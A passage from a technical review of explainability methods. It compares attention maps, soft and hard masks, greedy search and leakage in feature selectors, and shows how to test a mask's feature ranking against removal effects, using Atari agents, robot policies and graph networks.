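The effect of removing a cell depends on both its weight and how far its value lies from the weighted average. If all the values are equal, even a cell with a weight of 0.9 can be removed without any effect.

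Each cell also draws on a wider area of the frame than the spot it marks. By the layer sizes Mott and colleagues list, each cell draws on 20 by 20 pixels after the convolutional layers, although neighbouring cells are only 8 pixels apart. The memory layer then combines each cell with its neighbours, which widens the area to 36 by 36 pixels. It probably does the same with what it has stored from earlier steps, so information can spread farther over time. A bright cell on the paddle may therefore carry information about the ball.

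### The 2019 dispute over language models

Language researchers had this argument in 2019 about models that give each word of a text an attention weight. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input. The other was leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when a word is removed. The attention weights did not correlate strongly with either measure, but the two measures correlated well with each other.

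In their second experiment, they looked for alternative heatmaps by shuffling the weights at random, and then by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same. They found such weights, and argued that a heatmap can hardly explain a prediction if a very different one goes with the same prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces one of their examples, a text in which John and Sandra each travel to the garden. Attention can presumably move from one mention of the garden to the other without changing the answer, which is another instance of the redundant features problem.

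Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's search had too few constraints. A real model uses one set of parameters to compute the weights for every text. Jain and Wallace searched for weights separately for each text, without involving those parameters, so they may have found weights that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. One is to train a complete second model to make similar predictions with different weights. Another is to measure how much the weights normally vary between training runs with different random seeds.

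The reply's objections weaken the evidence from the experiment with alternative weights, but they don't apply to the weak correlation with leave-one-out, which is the closer of the two measures to a causal effect. They also don't refute the rescaling argument, because network 2 is a complete network with its own parameters.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased weights instead of replacing them. They trained models to sort questions by topic and to predict the ratings of reviews. Then they set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and compared the effect with that of erasing a random weight. Erasing the largest weight had the larger effect in the vast majority of cases. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often almost equal. In the models they report in detail, more than 80 percent of the documents in each of four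 datasets kept the same predicted class after either erasure.

They then erased weights from the top of the ranking down until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks importance well, the class should change after few erasures. For comparison, they did the same with rankings by gradient, by gradient times attention, and by chance. Attention usually did better than chance but often much worse than the gradient. In 10 of 16 models, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for over half of the documents. In all 16, the gradient did better on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention did.

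These 16 models all had an encoder, a set of layers that mixes information between neighbouring words or across the whole text before attention applies. Serrano and Smith also trained models without an encoder. In those models, the class changed after far fewer erasures, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder, which reads the full text, spreads the signal from a few informative words over many positions. The erasure formula above fits this explanation. If mixing makes the values more alike, each is closer to their average, and erasing or shuffling the weights has less effect.

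### What carries over to agents

Rescaling and mixing apply to any network that has layers before and after its attention, including Mott's agent. Redundancy may be less of a problem in games. A review can express the same opinion in five sentences, but a frame of Breakout has only one ball, so erasing the ball's cell could matter more than erasing a sentence. But the memory layer may also store the ball's recent position in other cells.

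Without a query that changes from step to step, a cell's weight depends only on the cell's own content and position, apart from the division in the softmax. The network could include such a weight in the value and get the same product without attention. The weight then works as a gate, one more factor in computing the cell's features, so its size means little on its own.

Mott's agent is more selective than a gate, because the same cell can get a high weight at one moment and a low one the next, depending on what the agent has seen. Mott and colleagues also trained a version with fixed queries. The original scored higher on five of seven games and tied on Enduro, but on Seaquest it reached only 28 percent of human performance, while the fixed version reached 1,436 percent. Queries that change therefore usually help an agent play, but better scores do not show that the weights rank features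 correctly.

In some agents, the weights also carry information. Each value in Mott's agent includes the position code, so the answer contains an average position whatever else is in the cells. Suppose the code were the column number, and a query put all its weight on the ball's cell in column 12. The answer would contain the number 12, and the agent could locate the ball even if the rest of that cell's value were zero. Mott and colleagues designed the agent to be able to match a query to content and read back a location. A test that blanked the cell's content but kept the weights would therefore leave the ball's location available to the agent, much as the shape of a hard mask can reveal what the mask removed.

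Attention can be high even where the frame is empty. In Space Invaders, two spots of high attention follow the player's ship, one on either side, and the agent dodges when a bullet crosses one of them. Mott and colleagues call these spots tripwires. Blacking out an empty tripwire changes nothing in the frame, so a removal test would give it an importance of zero, but drawing a bullet there might make the agent move at once. Both results would be correct, because the attention marks a place where something could matter, while removal measures what matters in the current frame. A check of built-in attention should therefore add objects as well as remove them.

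### Maps that look random and maps that look clear

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, examined the attention maps of Mott's agents in games the agents had learned. They counted a game as learned if the agent scored above 10 percent of human performance. In Ice Hockey, Boxing, Chopper Command and Crazy Climber, the attention looked random to them, and they could hardly connect it with what was happening on the screen.

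Ten percent is a low threshold. In Mott and colleagues' results, the attention agent scored 64 percent on Ice Hockey and only 12 percent on Chopper Command, where an agent without attention scored 5,885 percent. But it scored 744 percent on Boxing and 644 percent on Crazy Climber, so the maps that viewers could not understand in those two games came from a very capable agent.

Pham and Cangelosi attribute inaccurate attention masks to the convolutional layers. When the windows of these layers overlap, one object can affect several cells, and a heatmap enlarged to the size of the frame may not line up with the objects. Their design uses non-overlapping windows before the attention step, so each weight belongs to one block of pixels. It uses overlapping windows after that step to help the agent learn. They report clear and accurate masks in all 57 games.

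Both sets of maps were judged by eye. Nobody changed the frame to test whether the bright areas mattered to the agent, so the random-looking maps might still describe their agents correctly. Tripwires, which are fixed spots an agent watches for an object to cross, would look odd to anyone who expected attention to fall on objects.

The clear masks are also poor evidence of what a good agent relies on, because Pham and Cangelosi write that they appeared regardless of how well the agent scored. Their attention is also a gate, since two small layers compute each cell's weight from that cell's own features, without a query. Separate windows make it clearer which pixels a weight refers to, but not how much those pixels affect the action.

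### Attention and measured effects in robot policies

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They contain many layers of attention, and in 2026 researchers began to compare that attention with the effects of interventions.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, made the most direct comparison, using the π0.5 policy. To compute their intervention score, they blur a random selection of image patches and record how much the robot's action changes. They repeat this with 100 random selections, and a patch scores highly if the action tends to change a lot when that patch is blurred.

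To compare the intervention score with attention, they edited parts of the image that should not affect the task, such as the background, in 1,000 episodes. For every edit, they measured how much the action changed and how much each heatmap changed. Across three kinds of edit, the correlation between these two changes was 0.49 to 0.64 for attention, 0.64 to 0.78 for the intervention score, and 0.33 to 0.47 for a third heatmap based only on the size of the numbers inside the network.

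So attention in π0.5 follows changes in behaviour to some extent. But the comparison favours the intervention score, because that score itself measures changes in the action. It also doesn't test the ranking, since a heatmap that put the patches in the wrong order both before and after an edit could still change by the right amount. Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing the ranking, though only with example images from a task in which the robot closes a jar. In those images, the intervention score highlights the gripper and the lid, while attention spreads over the background.

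*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind SSINet, studied π0.5 and another policy, OpenVLA. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, the patch with the most attention lay on the robot or on an object the task required 96 percent of the time in OpenVLA and 63 percent in π0.5. A reader of these figures might expect OpenVLA to depend more on the image than π0.5 does.

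They then blocked attention from the action to the image while the model generated the action. The table gives the success rates, in percent, on four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | π0.5, normal | π0.5, image blocked | OpenVLA, normal | OpenVLA, image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 93.5 | 0 | 58 | 1 |
| Goal | 96 | 4 | 74.5 | 16 |
| Spatial | 98.5 | 0 | 75.5 | 44 |
| Object | 99.5 | 0 | 74 | 32.5 |

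On three of the four sets, OpenVLA coped better without direct access to the image, despite its more focused attention. Blocking its attention to the text instead reduced its success to zero on all four. This is probably partly because the text comes after the image in OpenVLA's input, so the positions that hold the words may also hold visual information by the time the model generates an action. If so, some of the weight on a word is weight on the image. The evidence is only suggestive, because the attention figures come from LIBERO-10 alone, where both models failed almost completely.

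The same study also hid things in the image itself by painting background over them. For π0.5, hiding the target object did the most damage, lowering average success by about 76 points. OpenVLA lost about 48 points when the object was hidden and 69 when the whole robot was. The overlap between the brightest patches and the target objects was almost the same in both models, 0.14 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reader could not tell from these overlaps that hiding the robot would hurt OpenVLA more than hiding the object. Shi, Ren and colleagues do not report how well the attention on a patch predicts the effect of hiding it, and neither do the other studies of agents described here.

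One obstacle is computing time. Zhang and colleagues needed 5.2 seconds to compute their score for one decision, which the policy itself makes in 0.08 seconds. A gradient is much faster to compute, because one backward pass through the network estimates the effects of all its parts at once. But the estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. For example, the function max(0, x) is flat below zero. If x rises from −1 to 3, the output rises by 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero.

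In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi measured how much this matters. They gave two robot policies altered instructions, for example with "left" in place of "right". They then replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output under the original instruction and recorded the effect on the policy's error. This procedure, called activation patching, intervenes inside the network. They compared it with attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients.

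In GR00T N1.7, a policy from NVIDIA, the rank correlation between the shortcut's estimates and the real effects was 0.97. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.10, not significantly different from zero. Leaving out the instructions with swapped directions raised it only to 0.25, which was still not significant. For some layers of π0.5, the shortcut predicted almost no effect from swapped directions where the real effect was large. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the shortcut's reliability depends on the model.

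Their experiment ranks layers by their response to changed words, so it doesn't show whether gradients would rank image patches correctly, but it does affect how to check attention in an agent. Jain and Wallace could put some trust in gradients because their gradients agreed with leave-one-out results, and Serrano and Smith tested each ranking by erasing attention weights. If attention and gradients disagree in a policy like π0.5, either could be wrong, and only interventions on that policy can show which is.

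## How hard masks differ from soft masks

Anyone who draws a hard mask claims that the kept features are sufficient, meaning that an agent that sees only those features will act as it did on the full frame. In the invented game, we can check this with one run by blacking out the score display and the border and seeing whether the agent still makes the same move. Even if it does, it may not need all three remaining objects. Testing that would take three more runs, each with a different one of those objects also blacked out.

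Unlike a hard mask, a soft mask puts features in order, but it is harder to check. Running the agent on the dimmed frame shows that this combination of brightness levels preserves the action, but many other combinations might too, including some that order the features differently. The dimmed features also remain partly visible, even the border, which has a mask value of 0.2.

### An agent with two thresholds

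For example, an agent might read two inputs, x1 and x2, and act only if x1 exceeds 0.4 and x2 exceeds 0.1. When both inputs are 1, it acts. The soft mask that preserves this action with the smallest total weight has values just above 0.4 for x1 and 0.1 for x2.

| Mask for (x1, x2) | Total | Does the agent act? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| (0.41, 0.11) | 0.52 | Yes |
| (0.41, 0) | 0.41 | No |
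| (1, 0) | 1 | No |
| (0, 1) | 1 | No |

Removing either x1 or x2 stops the agent, and neither input is enough by itself. The inputs therefore tie on necessity and sufficiency, and each contributes one half on average. The soft mask (0.41, 0.11) makes x1 look almost four times as important as x2. The only hard mask that preserves the action keeps both inputs, so it shows the tie correctly.

As with the agent that reacts only to pixels brighter than 100, the soft values measured how far each input could fade, which is almost 60 percent for x1 and almost 90 percent for x2. If fog dimmed both inputs equally, x1 would fail first, so the soft mask ranks them correctly for someone who wants to know about fog. But most viewers want to know how much the action depends on each feature being present at all.

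### Half a feature can be a different feature

Dimming a feature can also change what it means. Any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the input, and this addition may affect the model's output. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) call this the "introduced evidence" problem, a term they credit to earlier work on image models.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales on days below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales on warmer days. Suppose a model has learned this rule and today's temperature is 30°C. A soft mask value of 0.5 turns 30°C into 15°C, so the model treats a warm day as a cold one and uses hot chocolate sales. Its output is then based on a wrong temperature rather than on partial information about the right one.

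The same difficulty arises with links in a network. One paper either cites another or doesn't, so the training data for a citation model contains no links with a value of 0.3.

A hard mask avoids the values in between, but the replacement value can still act as evidence. For example, multiplying 30°C by 0 gives 0°C, which is also a cold day. Yuan and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they write that masks of zeros and ones avoid the problem because they introduce no new numerical value.

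De Cao and colleagues object to intermediate values for a different reason: any value above zero lets information through. A mask value of 0.05 reduces a pixel's brightness from 200 to 10, which looks black to a viewer, but a network can multiply it by 20 in its first layer and recover the original. A low mask value therefore doesn't show that the agent can do without a feature.

### Ways to find a hard mask

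Five objects allow 32 hard masks, and a computer can try them all. An Atari frame of 7,056 pixels allows 2^7056, which is too many to try. Soft masks can be trained by gradient descent, but this doesn't work directly for hard masks, because the gradient of a jump from 0 to 1 is undefined at the jump and zero everywhere else.

Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, explain graph neural networks with a greedy search called Zorro. These networks classify an item in a network, such as a paper linked to others by citations, using the item's own features and those of its neighbours. Zorro starts with an empty selection, tries adding items and features one at a time, and keeps whichever addition raises a fidelity score the most. It stops when the score passes a threshold, which Funke and colleagues set at 0.85 or 0.98.

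Zorro computes fidelity by keeping the selected values, replacing all the others with random values from the dataset, and checking whether the model still predicts the same class. It does this 100 times, and the fidelity is the share of trials in which the prediction stays the same.

Funke and colleagues use many fillings because a single one can make a useless selection look sufficient. In their example, a model outputs 1 if four values add up to at least 0. If zeros replace all four values, the sum is 0 and the output is still 1, so even an empty selection preserves the prediction. Changing one of the zeros to −1 changes the output. The same problem may well arise with agents. If a driving agent goes straight when it sees a black frame, then a mask that removes everything counts as sufficient on every frame where the agent goes straight.

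Random fillings can also make greedy search miss a necessary feature. Suppose the threshold agent's two inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the data. With nothing selected, a random filling makes the agent act with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Selecting x1 raises this to 0.9, while selecting x2 raises it only to 0.6, so greedy search picks x1 first. If the fidelity threshold is 0.85, the search then stops and leaves out x2, which the agent also needs in order to act. If the threshold is 0.98, the search continues and selects both. Yuan and colleagues add that greedy search can get stuck in a local optimum.

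De Cao and colleagues' method, DiffMask, instead gives each input a random gate whose value comes from a distribution called hard concrete. The method draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches it to a slightly wider range, and clips results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. If the wider range goes from −0.1 to 1.1, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then exactly 0, while a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Training therefore removes some inputs completely, and the gate values between 0 and 1 provide a gradient.

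The penalty in DiffMask counts the inputs whose gates are not exactly 0, so a gate at 0.41 adds as much to the penalty as a gate at 1. For the threshold agent, dimming an input would not lower the penalty, and both gates should end up open. After training, each input's score is the probability that its gate is not zero. A score of 0.7 means that the input gets through in 70 percent of draws, not that it is dimmed by 30 percent. The score alone does not establish whether inputs that get through more often are more important.

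Even good approximations often miss the smallest set. De Cao and colleagues compared a version of their gates with an exact search on sentences of up to 25 words from a sentiment classification task. The gates found an optimal set for 33 percent of the sentences, while REINFORCE, a common alternative from reinforcement learning, found one for 9 percent.

The selection can also be part of the agent. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent that divides the frame into patches, ranks them by attention, and uses only the top k to choose an action. This agent learned to play with missing patches, which an agent trained on full frames has never encountered. But k is fixed, so the agent selects as many patches in an empty scene as in a crowded one.

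### How Zorro compared with soft masks

Funke and colleagues compared Zorro with several other methods, including GNNExplainer, which trains soft masks for the features and links of a graph. They needed a measure of size that works for both kinds of mask, and chose entropy. They divide each mask value by the total, so that the values p_i add up to 1, and compute

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

If a hard mask keeps 15 features, H is ln 15, or about 2.7, so e^H is 15. For any mask, e^H can therefore serve as an effective number of features.

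The table shows their results for one type of network, a graph convolutional network, on the citation dataset Cora, which has 1,433 features. The effective numbers are calculated from the reported entropies. Validity is the share of predictions that stay the same when zeros replace everything outside the selection. For soft masks, the entropy is calculated from the mask without a cut-off.

| Method | Mask | Entropy of feature mask | Effective number of features | Fidelity | Validity |
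|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Soft | 7.27 | About 1,430 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Gradient | Soft | 4.08 | 59 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| PGM-Explainer | Hard, graph items only | None | None | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Zorro, threshold 0.85 | Hard | 1.91 | 7 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Zorro, threshold 0.98 | Hard | 2.69 | 15 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Nothing selected | Empty | None | None | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Across three datasets and four types of network, Funke and colleagues report that Zorro with the higher threshold improved on the best competitor by an average of 20 percent in fidelity and 11 percent in validity. The fidelity gain is partly expected, because Zorro searches for masks that score well on fidelity. The validity gain is better evidence, but the two measures are closely related, since validity tests whether a prediction is preserved when the rest of the input is set to zero and fidelity tests whether it is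 preserved when the rest is random.

GNNExplainer's feature masks were almost uniform, so any ranking based on their values rests on tiny differences. The highest possible entropy for 1,433 features is ln 1,433 = 7.27, which a mask reaches only if all its values are equal. GNNExplainer reached 7.27 on all four types of network, and its entropies on the other two datasets were within about 0.01 of their maximums.

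Zorro and GNNExplainer also differ in what they optimise and how they search, so the comparison doesn't show that hard masks are better because they are hard. PGM-Explainer produces hard masks too, and its validity in the table is no higher than GNNExplainer's. In image classification, Phang and colleagues (2020) found no major gain from discrete masks on their localisation measures, possibly because most of their soft masks already had values close to 0 or 1. Localisation measures also wouldn't detect that features were ranked in the wrong order if the mask had located them correctly.

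### Turning a soft mask into a hard one

Researchers often convert soft masks into hard ones, either by keeping every feature above a cut-off or by keeping a top percentage of features. In the invented game, a cut-off of 0.55 keeps the ball, the paddle and the gap, while keeping the top 40 percent of objects leaves only the ball and the paddle. The score display has a value of exactly 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 keeps it only if the rule includes values equal to the cut-off.

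Converting a soft mask to a hard mask creates a frame that the agent has not yet processed. The ball goes from a brightness of 180 back to 200, and the score display goes from 100 to 0. The agent therefore has to run again on the new frame, because its agreement on the dimmed frame may not carry over to it.

Converting a soft mask to a hard one can stop the threshold agent from acting. The soft mask (0.41, 0.11) preserves its action. A cut-off of 0.5 removes both inputs, and either a cut-off of 0.3 or keeping the top half removes x2. The agent stops acting in all three cases. Only a cut-off below 0.11 works, which can't be inferred from the mask.

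A drop in agreement can have several causes. The removed features may have carried information while they were dim, as x2 did. The kept features may have balanced each other at their dimmed levels, so restoring them to full brightness changes the output. Or the agent may be reacting to the new black areas and their edges. Restoring the removed features one at a time tests the first explanation, and changing the replacement value tests the third.

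If agreement doesn't drop, the agent didn't need the intermediate values to choose its action. This shows that the kept set is sufficient, but it doesn't support the order within the set, because a heatmap with the kept objects in reverse order would have produced the same hard mask and passed the same check.

If an agent's output is continuous, converting a soft mask to a hard one can increase or decrease the error. The best soft mask for the linear agent with contributions of 4, 2 and 1 was (1, 1, 0.5), which lowers the output from 7 to 6.5. A cut-off of 0.6 removes the third feature and lowers the output to 6, while a cut-off of 0.4 keeps the whole feature and restores the output to 7.

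Agreement also needs a baseline, such as how often the agent chooses its original action when the frame is black. Suppose an agent chooses its original action on 97 of 100 frames with the soft mask and on 70 with the hard one. If it originally stood still on 65 of the 100 frames, and also stands still when the frame is black, then black frames alone would produce 65 matches. On the real datasets in the Zorro study, selecting no features preserved between 8 and 50 percent of predictions, depending on the network and the data.

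Funke and colleagues also converted soft masks on artificial graphs with small house-shaped groups of five items, where the expected explanation for classifying an item as part of a house was the house itself. They kept the top five items from each soft mask. House items made up 40 percent of GNNExplainer's selections and 89 percent of those from a method that multiplies gradients by inputs. Yet the gradient method's fidelity was 0.56, barely higher than the 0.55 for an empty selection. A converted mask can therefore select the features people expect without preserving what the model does. Funke and colleagues note that the network only had to distinguish two communities, so it may not have relied much on the houses.

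For methods that select items or links, *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) uses five cut-offs instead of one, keeping the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn. At each level, it measures how much the model's score for the predicted class falls when only the selection remains, and how much it falls when only the selection is removed. It then averages each measure over the five levels. A good selection causes a small fall when it is all that remains and a large fall when it is removed.

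With these and other measures, Rathee and colleagues found "no clear winner" among nine methods, including Zorro. This result is more cautious than that of the Zorro study, which the same four researchers wrote. Averaging across levels also hides where a mask fails, because good performance at 50 percent can offset bad performance at 1 percent. Results at each level are more informative, and nested hard masks of this kind can themselves be used to rank features.

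Ellinson and colleagues train a soft mask in Hide&Seek and count a feature as important if its mask value is above 0.5. On artificial data with known answers, this threshold selected nearly all the relevant features and few irrelevant ones. They then ranked 100 genes by average mask value to explain how a model distinguishes types of breast cancer. The top two genes have established links to breast cancer, but the tests on artificial data had checked only which features passed 0.5, not their order.

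### Edges, search costs and rival sets

Cutting a region out of a frame creates a sharp edge. A driving agent may mistake the border between grey tarmac and a blacked-out area for a line on the road. Soft masks can fade more gradually, so they may avoid this fault. Blurring the edge of a hard mask brings back intermediate values and the objections to them.

Search is also slow. On the artificial graphs, Zorro needed 7 seconds per prediction with the lower threshold and 15 with the higher one, compared with 0.3 seconds for GNNExplainer and 0.01 for gradients. SubgraphX, which searches a tree of possible subgraphs, took 4,895 seconds. Search would be even slower on Atari frames. If Zorro treated each pixel as a candidate and tested each with 100 fillings, it would need 705,600 runs of the agent to choose the first pixel. Grouping pixels into objects or patches makes the search practical, but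 somebody has to choose the groups.

Even a perfect search may find several equally good sets of features. If the gap and the score display are interchangeable for the agent, the ball and the paddle are sufficient together with either one, but a hard mask shows only one of these sets. Funke and colleagues found non-overlapping sets in their graphs. They offer a version of Zorro that removes each set it finds from the candidates and searches again.

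Finding all the sufficient sets shows which features are necessary, which a single set can't show. With a fixed replacement value, a feature that belongs to every sufficient set is necessary, because no set without it preserves the action, so removing it alone changes the action. In the example, the ball and the paddle are in both sets, and each of the other two objects is in only one. The ball and the paddle are therefore necessary, as long as no other sufficient set leaves either of them out. The sets still don't rank the ball and the paddle against each other.

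A necessary feature can be missing from some sufficient sets, so the rule doesn't work in reverse. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two values add up to at least 0, and the values are 2 and −1. Replacing the 2 with 0 changes the output, so the 2 is necessary. But replacing both values with 0 preserves the output, so the empty set is sufficient.

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

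A mask's choice of features also carries information, which can make an explanation worthless. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with L2X, which trains two networks together. The selector receives the whole input and chooses which features to keep, and the predictor receives only those features. On images of handwritten digits, L2X was 96.0 percent accurate with one pixel kept per image.

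One pixel isn't enough to identify which of ten digits is in a picture. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it selected. For example, an upper-left pixel might mean 0 and a lower-right one 7. The predictor had learned the code because the two networks trained together. Jethani and colleagues prove that one selected feature is enough for such a code if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

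To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on images with randomly removed pixels, so it had no chance to learn what the selector's choices meant. On the digits, the evaluator was 11.4 percent accurate when given the pixels L2X had chosen, about as good as guessing. On chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart, accuracy fell from 75.0 percent with L2X's own predictor to 54.0 percent with the evaluator. They also built REAL-X, a method whose predictor learns from random selections. On the digits, accuracy fell only from 93.8 percent with REAL-X's own predictor to 86.7 percent with the evaluator.

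Leakage can also hide a feature that the model uses. In the café example, temperature matters every day because it determines which sales figures count. But if the selector and predictor are trained together, the selector can replace the temperature with 0 on every warm day, and the predictor can learn to treat 0 as a code for "warm". The predictions stay accurate, but the mask shows temperature as unimportant on those days.

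Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data where one input always determines which of the others matter. INVASE, another jointly trained method, marked that input as important only about 51 percent of the time, and L2X about 58 percent. REAL-X always marked it, and the median for Hide&Seek was also 100 percent. Hide&Seek mixes in random values from the data instead of zeros, which makes the mask harder to use as a code.

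*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines two kinds of leakage. Label leakage occurs when knowing that a particular selector chose the features changes the probability of the label, beyond what the selected values already reveal. Feature leakage occurs when the same knowledge changes the probabilities of the hidden values. In the paper's example, x1 and x2 are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is their sum.

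| x1 | x2 | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Someone who sees x2 = 1 and doesn't know how the selector works should consider labels 1 and 2 equally likely. But this selector shows x2 = 1 only when x1 is 0, so someone who knows how it works can tell that the label is 1. The selector hides 62.5 percent of the values, but its choice of what to show still reveals both the label and the hidden input in every row.

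Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values that selection reveals. To test existing methods, they built a problem with ten binary inputs and computed the best accuracy a leak-free method could reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage.

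Ellinson and colleagues nonetheless list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. They check whether the selector drops a feature that always matters, whereas Oosterhuis and colleagues apply a different standard, ruling out any dependence on hidden values. The theoretical guarantee for Hide&Seek covers only binary masks with replacements drawn to fit the kept features. The method itself uses soft masks and draws each replacement independently, so the evidence that it avoids leakage comes from experiments.

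The 2024 condition is hard for a mask on a game frame to meet. Oosterhuis and colleagues satisfy it by choosing features step by step, using only what the earlier steps have revealed, so the first choice can't depend on the input. In a game, such a method would have to start from the same patch, or the same random choice of patches, whatever the frame contained. SSINet's decoder works from the whole frame, so its masks almost certainly fail the condition.

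Failing it is less serious with a frozen agent, which can't learn a code for the decoder's choices as a new agent trained on the masked frames could. For frozen models, Jethani and colleagues worry instead that masked inputs differ from anything the model saw in training, and a decoder might exploit this. For example, a driving agent might turn left when a dark edge crosses grey tarmac, because the edge resembles a lane line. Training could then produce a decoder that creates such an edge whenever the original agent would turn left. The agent's actions on the masked and original frames would match, even though the kept pixels showed only bare road.

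One way to check whether the mask's outline alone makes the agent turn left is to preserve the outline and fill the area the mask keeps with plain grey. If the agent still turns left, but doesn't when the whole frame is grey, the outline is enough to produce the turn.

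## Testing the ranking by removing features from the input

The most direct way to test a mask's ranking is to remove features from the original frame and measure how much the agent's output changes. If the ranking is correct, removing features with higher mask values should change the output more. The mask is used only to rank features and doesn't dim the frame, so the agent sees the remaining features at full brightness.

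### From mask values to removal effects

A tester first has to decide what counts as a feature, preferably before looking at the heatmap. Objects usually work better than pixels, because blanking one pixel of a paddle rarely changes the agent's move even if the paddle is essential. For Atari games, the tester can read the positions of moving objects from the emulated console's memory. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using only frames in which all the objects were present and none overlapped. They studied saliency maps from other methods rather than soft masks, but testing a mask requires the same preparation.

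Next, the tester needs one number per object, either the average or the sum of its mask values. The choice matters because objects differ in size. Suppose the five objects in the invented game have these sizes:

| Object | Pixels | Average mask value | Sum of mask values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Paddle | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |
| Gap in the wall | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Score display | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
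| Border | 300 | 0.2 | 60 |

The sum ranks the border first and the ball last, because the border has 75 times as many pixels as the ball. Averages are safer, but they depend on how tight the outlines are. If the ball's outline were a box of 36 pixels, with 4 ball pixels at 0.9 and 32 background pixels at 0.1, the ball's average would be 0.19, just below the border's. Averages also can't undo the bias against large objects that comes from penalising every pixel the mask keeps.

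Beylier and colleagues used sums, and they tested how size affects them by training agents on versions of Pong with objects of different sizes. Doubling the size of the ball substantially increased its saliency even before training, when the agents had learned nothing about balls. After training, the effect of size is harder to separate from changes in the agent. With the larger ball, agents learned the game in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. The paddles' share of the saliency fell during training, perhaps because these agents relied more on following the ball.

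The tester also has to choose which output to measure. In a game, a natural choice is the probability of the move the agent preferred on the full frame. For a driving agent, it could be the steering angle. Counting how often the preferred move changes is a cruder measure. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, point out that an agent's other moves are sometimes only slightly less probable than the one it chooses. If left has probability 0.41 and right 0.40, removing an almost irrelevant object could change the preferred move, while an agent that prefers left at 0.95 might still prefer it after the tester removes an object it relies on.

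Removing an object from the input means replacing its pixels with something else. In the invented game, grey background can replace the ball, the paddle, the score display or the border, while removing the gap means filling it with bricks. If the agent receives four stacked frames, the object has to be removed from all of them, or the older frames will still show it.

The tester can now remove each object in turn, record the change and put the object back. Removing objects one at a time can miss redundant features, but with only five objects it is easy to run all 32 combinations on each frame. The tester can then calculate every object's necessity, sufficiency and Shapley value, and see which of these the mask's ranking matches best.

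### Scoring the five-object frame

Suppose the agent moves left with a probability of 0.80 on the full frame, and removing each object alone gives these invented results:

| Object | Mask value | Probability of moving left without the object | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Paddle | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gap in the wall | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Score display | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
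| Border | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Five objects form ten pairs, and the mask and the removal effects agree about the order of nine. Only the gap and the score display are the wrong way round. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the number of pairs:

τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

τ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If the tester had ranked the objects by the sums of their mask values, only three pairs would agree, and τ would be −0.4.

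A random ranking could also reach 0.8. Five objects have 120 possible orders. One matches the removal effects perfectly and four others differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a random order has a 5 in 120 chance, or about 0.04, of doing at least as well as the mask. Three objects have only 6 orders, so even a perfect match has a 1 in 6 probability of occurring by chance. With four objects, that probability is 1 in 24, but allowing one reversed pair raises it to 1 in 6.

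Kendall's correlation counts all reversed pairs equally. Swapping only the gap and the border in a perfect ranking would also lower τ to 0.8, although their effects differ by just 0.01. The mask's actual mistake is much worse, because the effects of the pair it reversed differ by 0.23. A report of τ should therefore include the effects. They can also be used to test the strongest reading of a mask, in which the differences between its values are meaningful. This mask fails that test because the gap's value is 0.4 above the border's, where the effects differ by 0.01, but only 0.2 below the paddle's, where they differ by 0.28.

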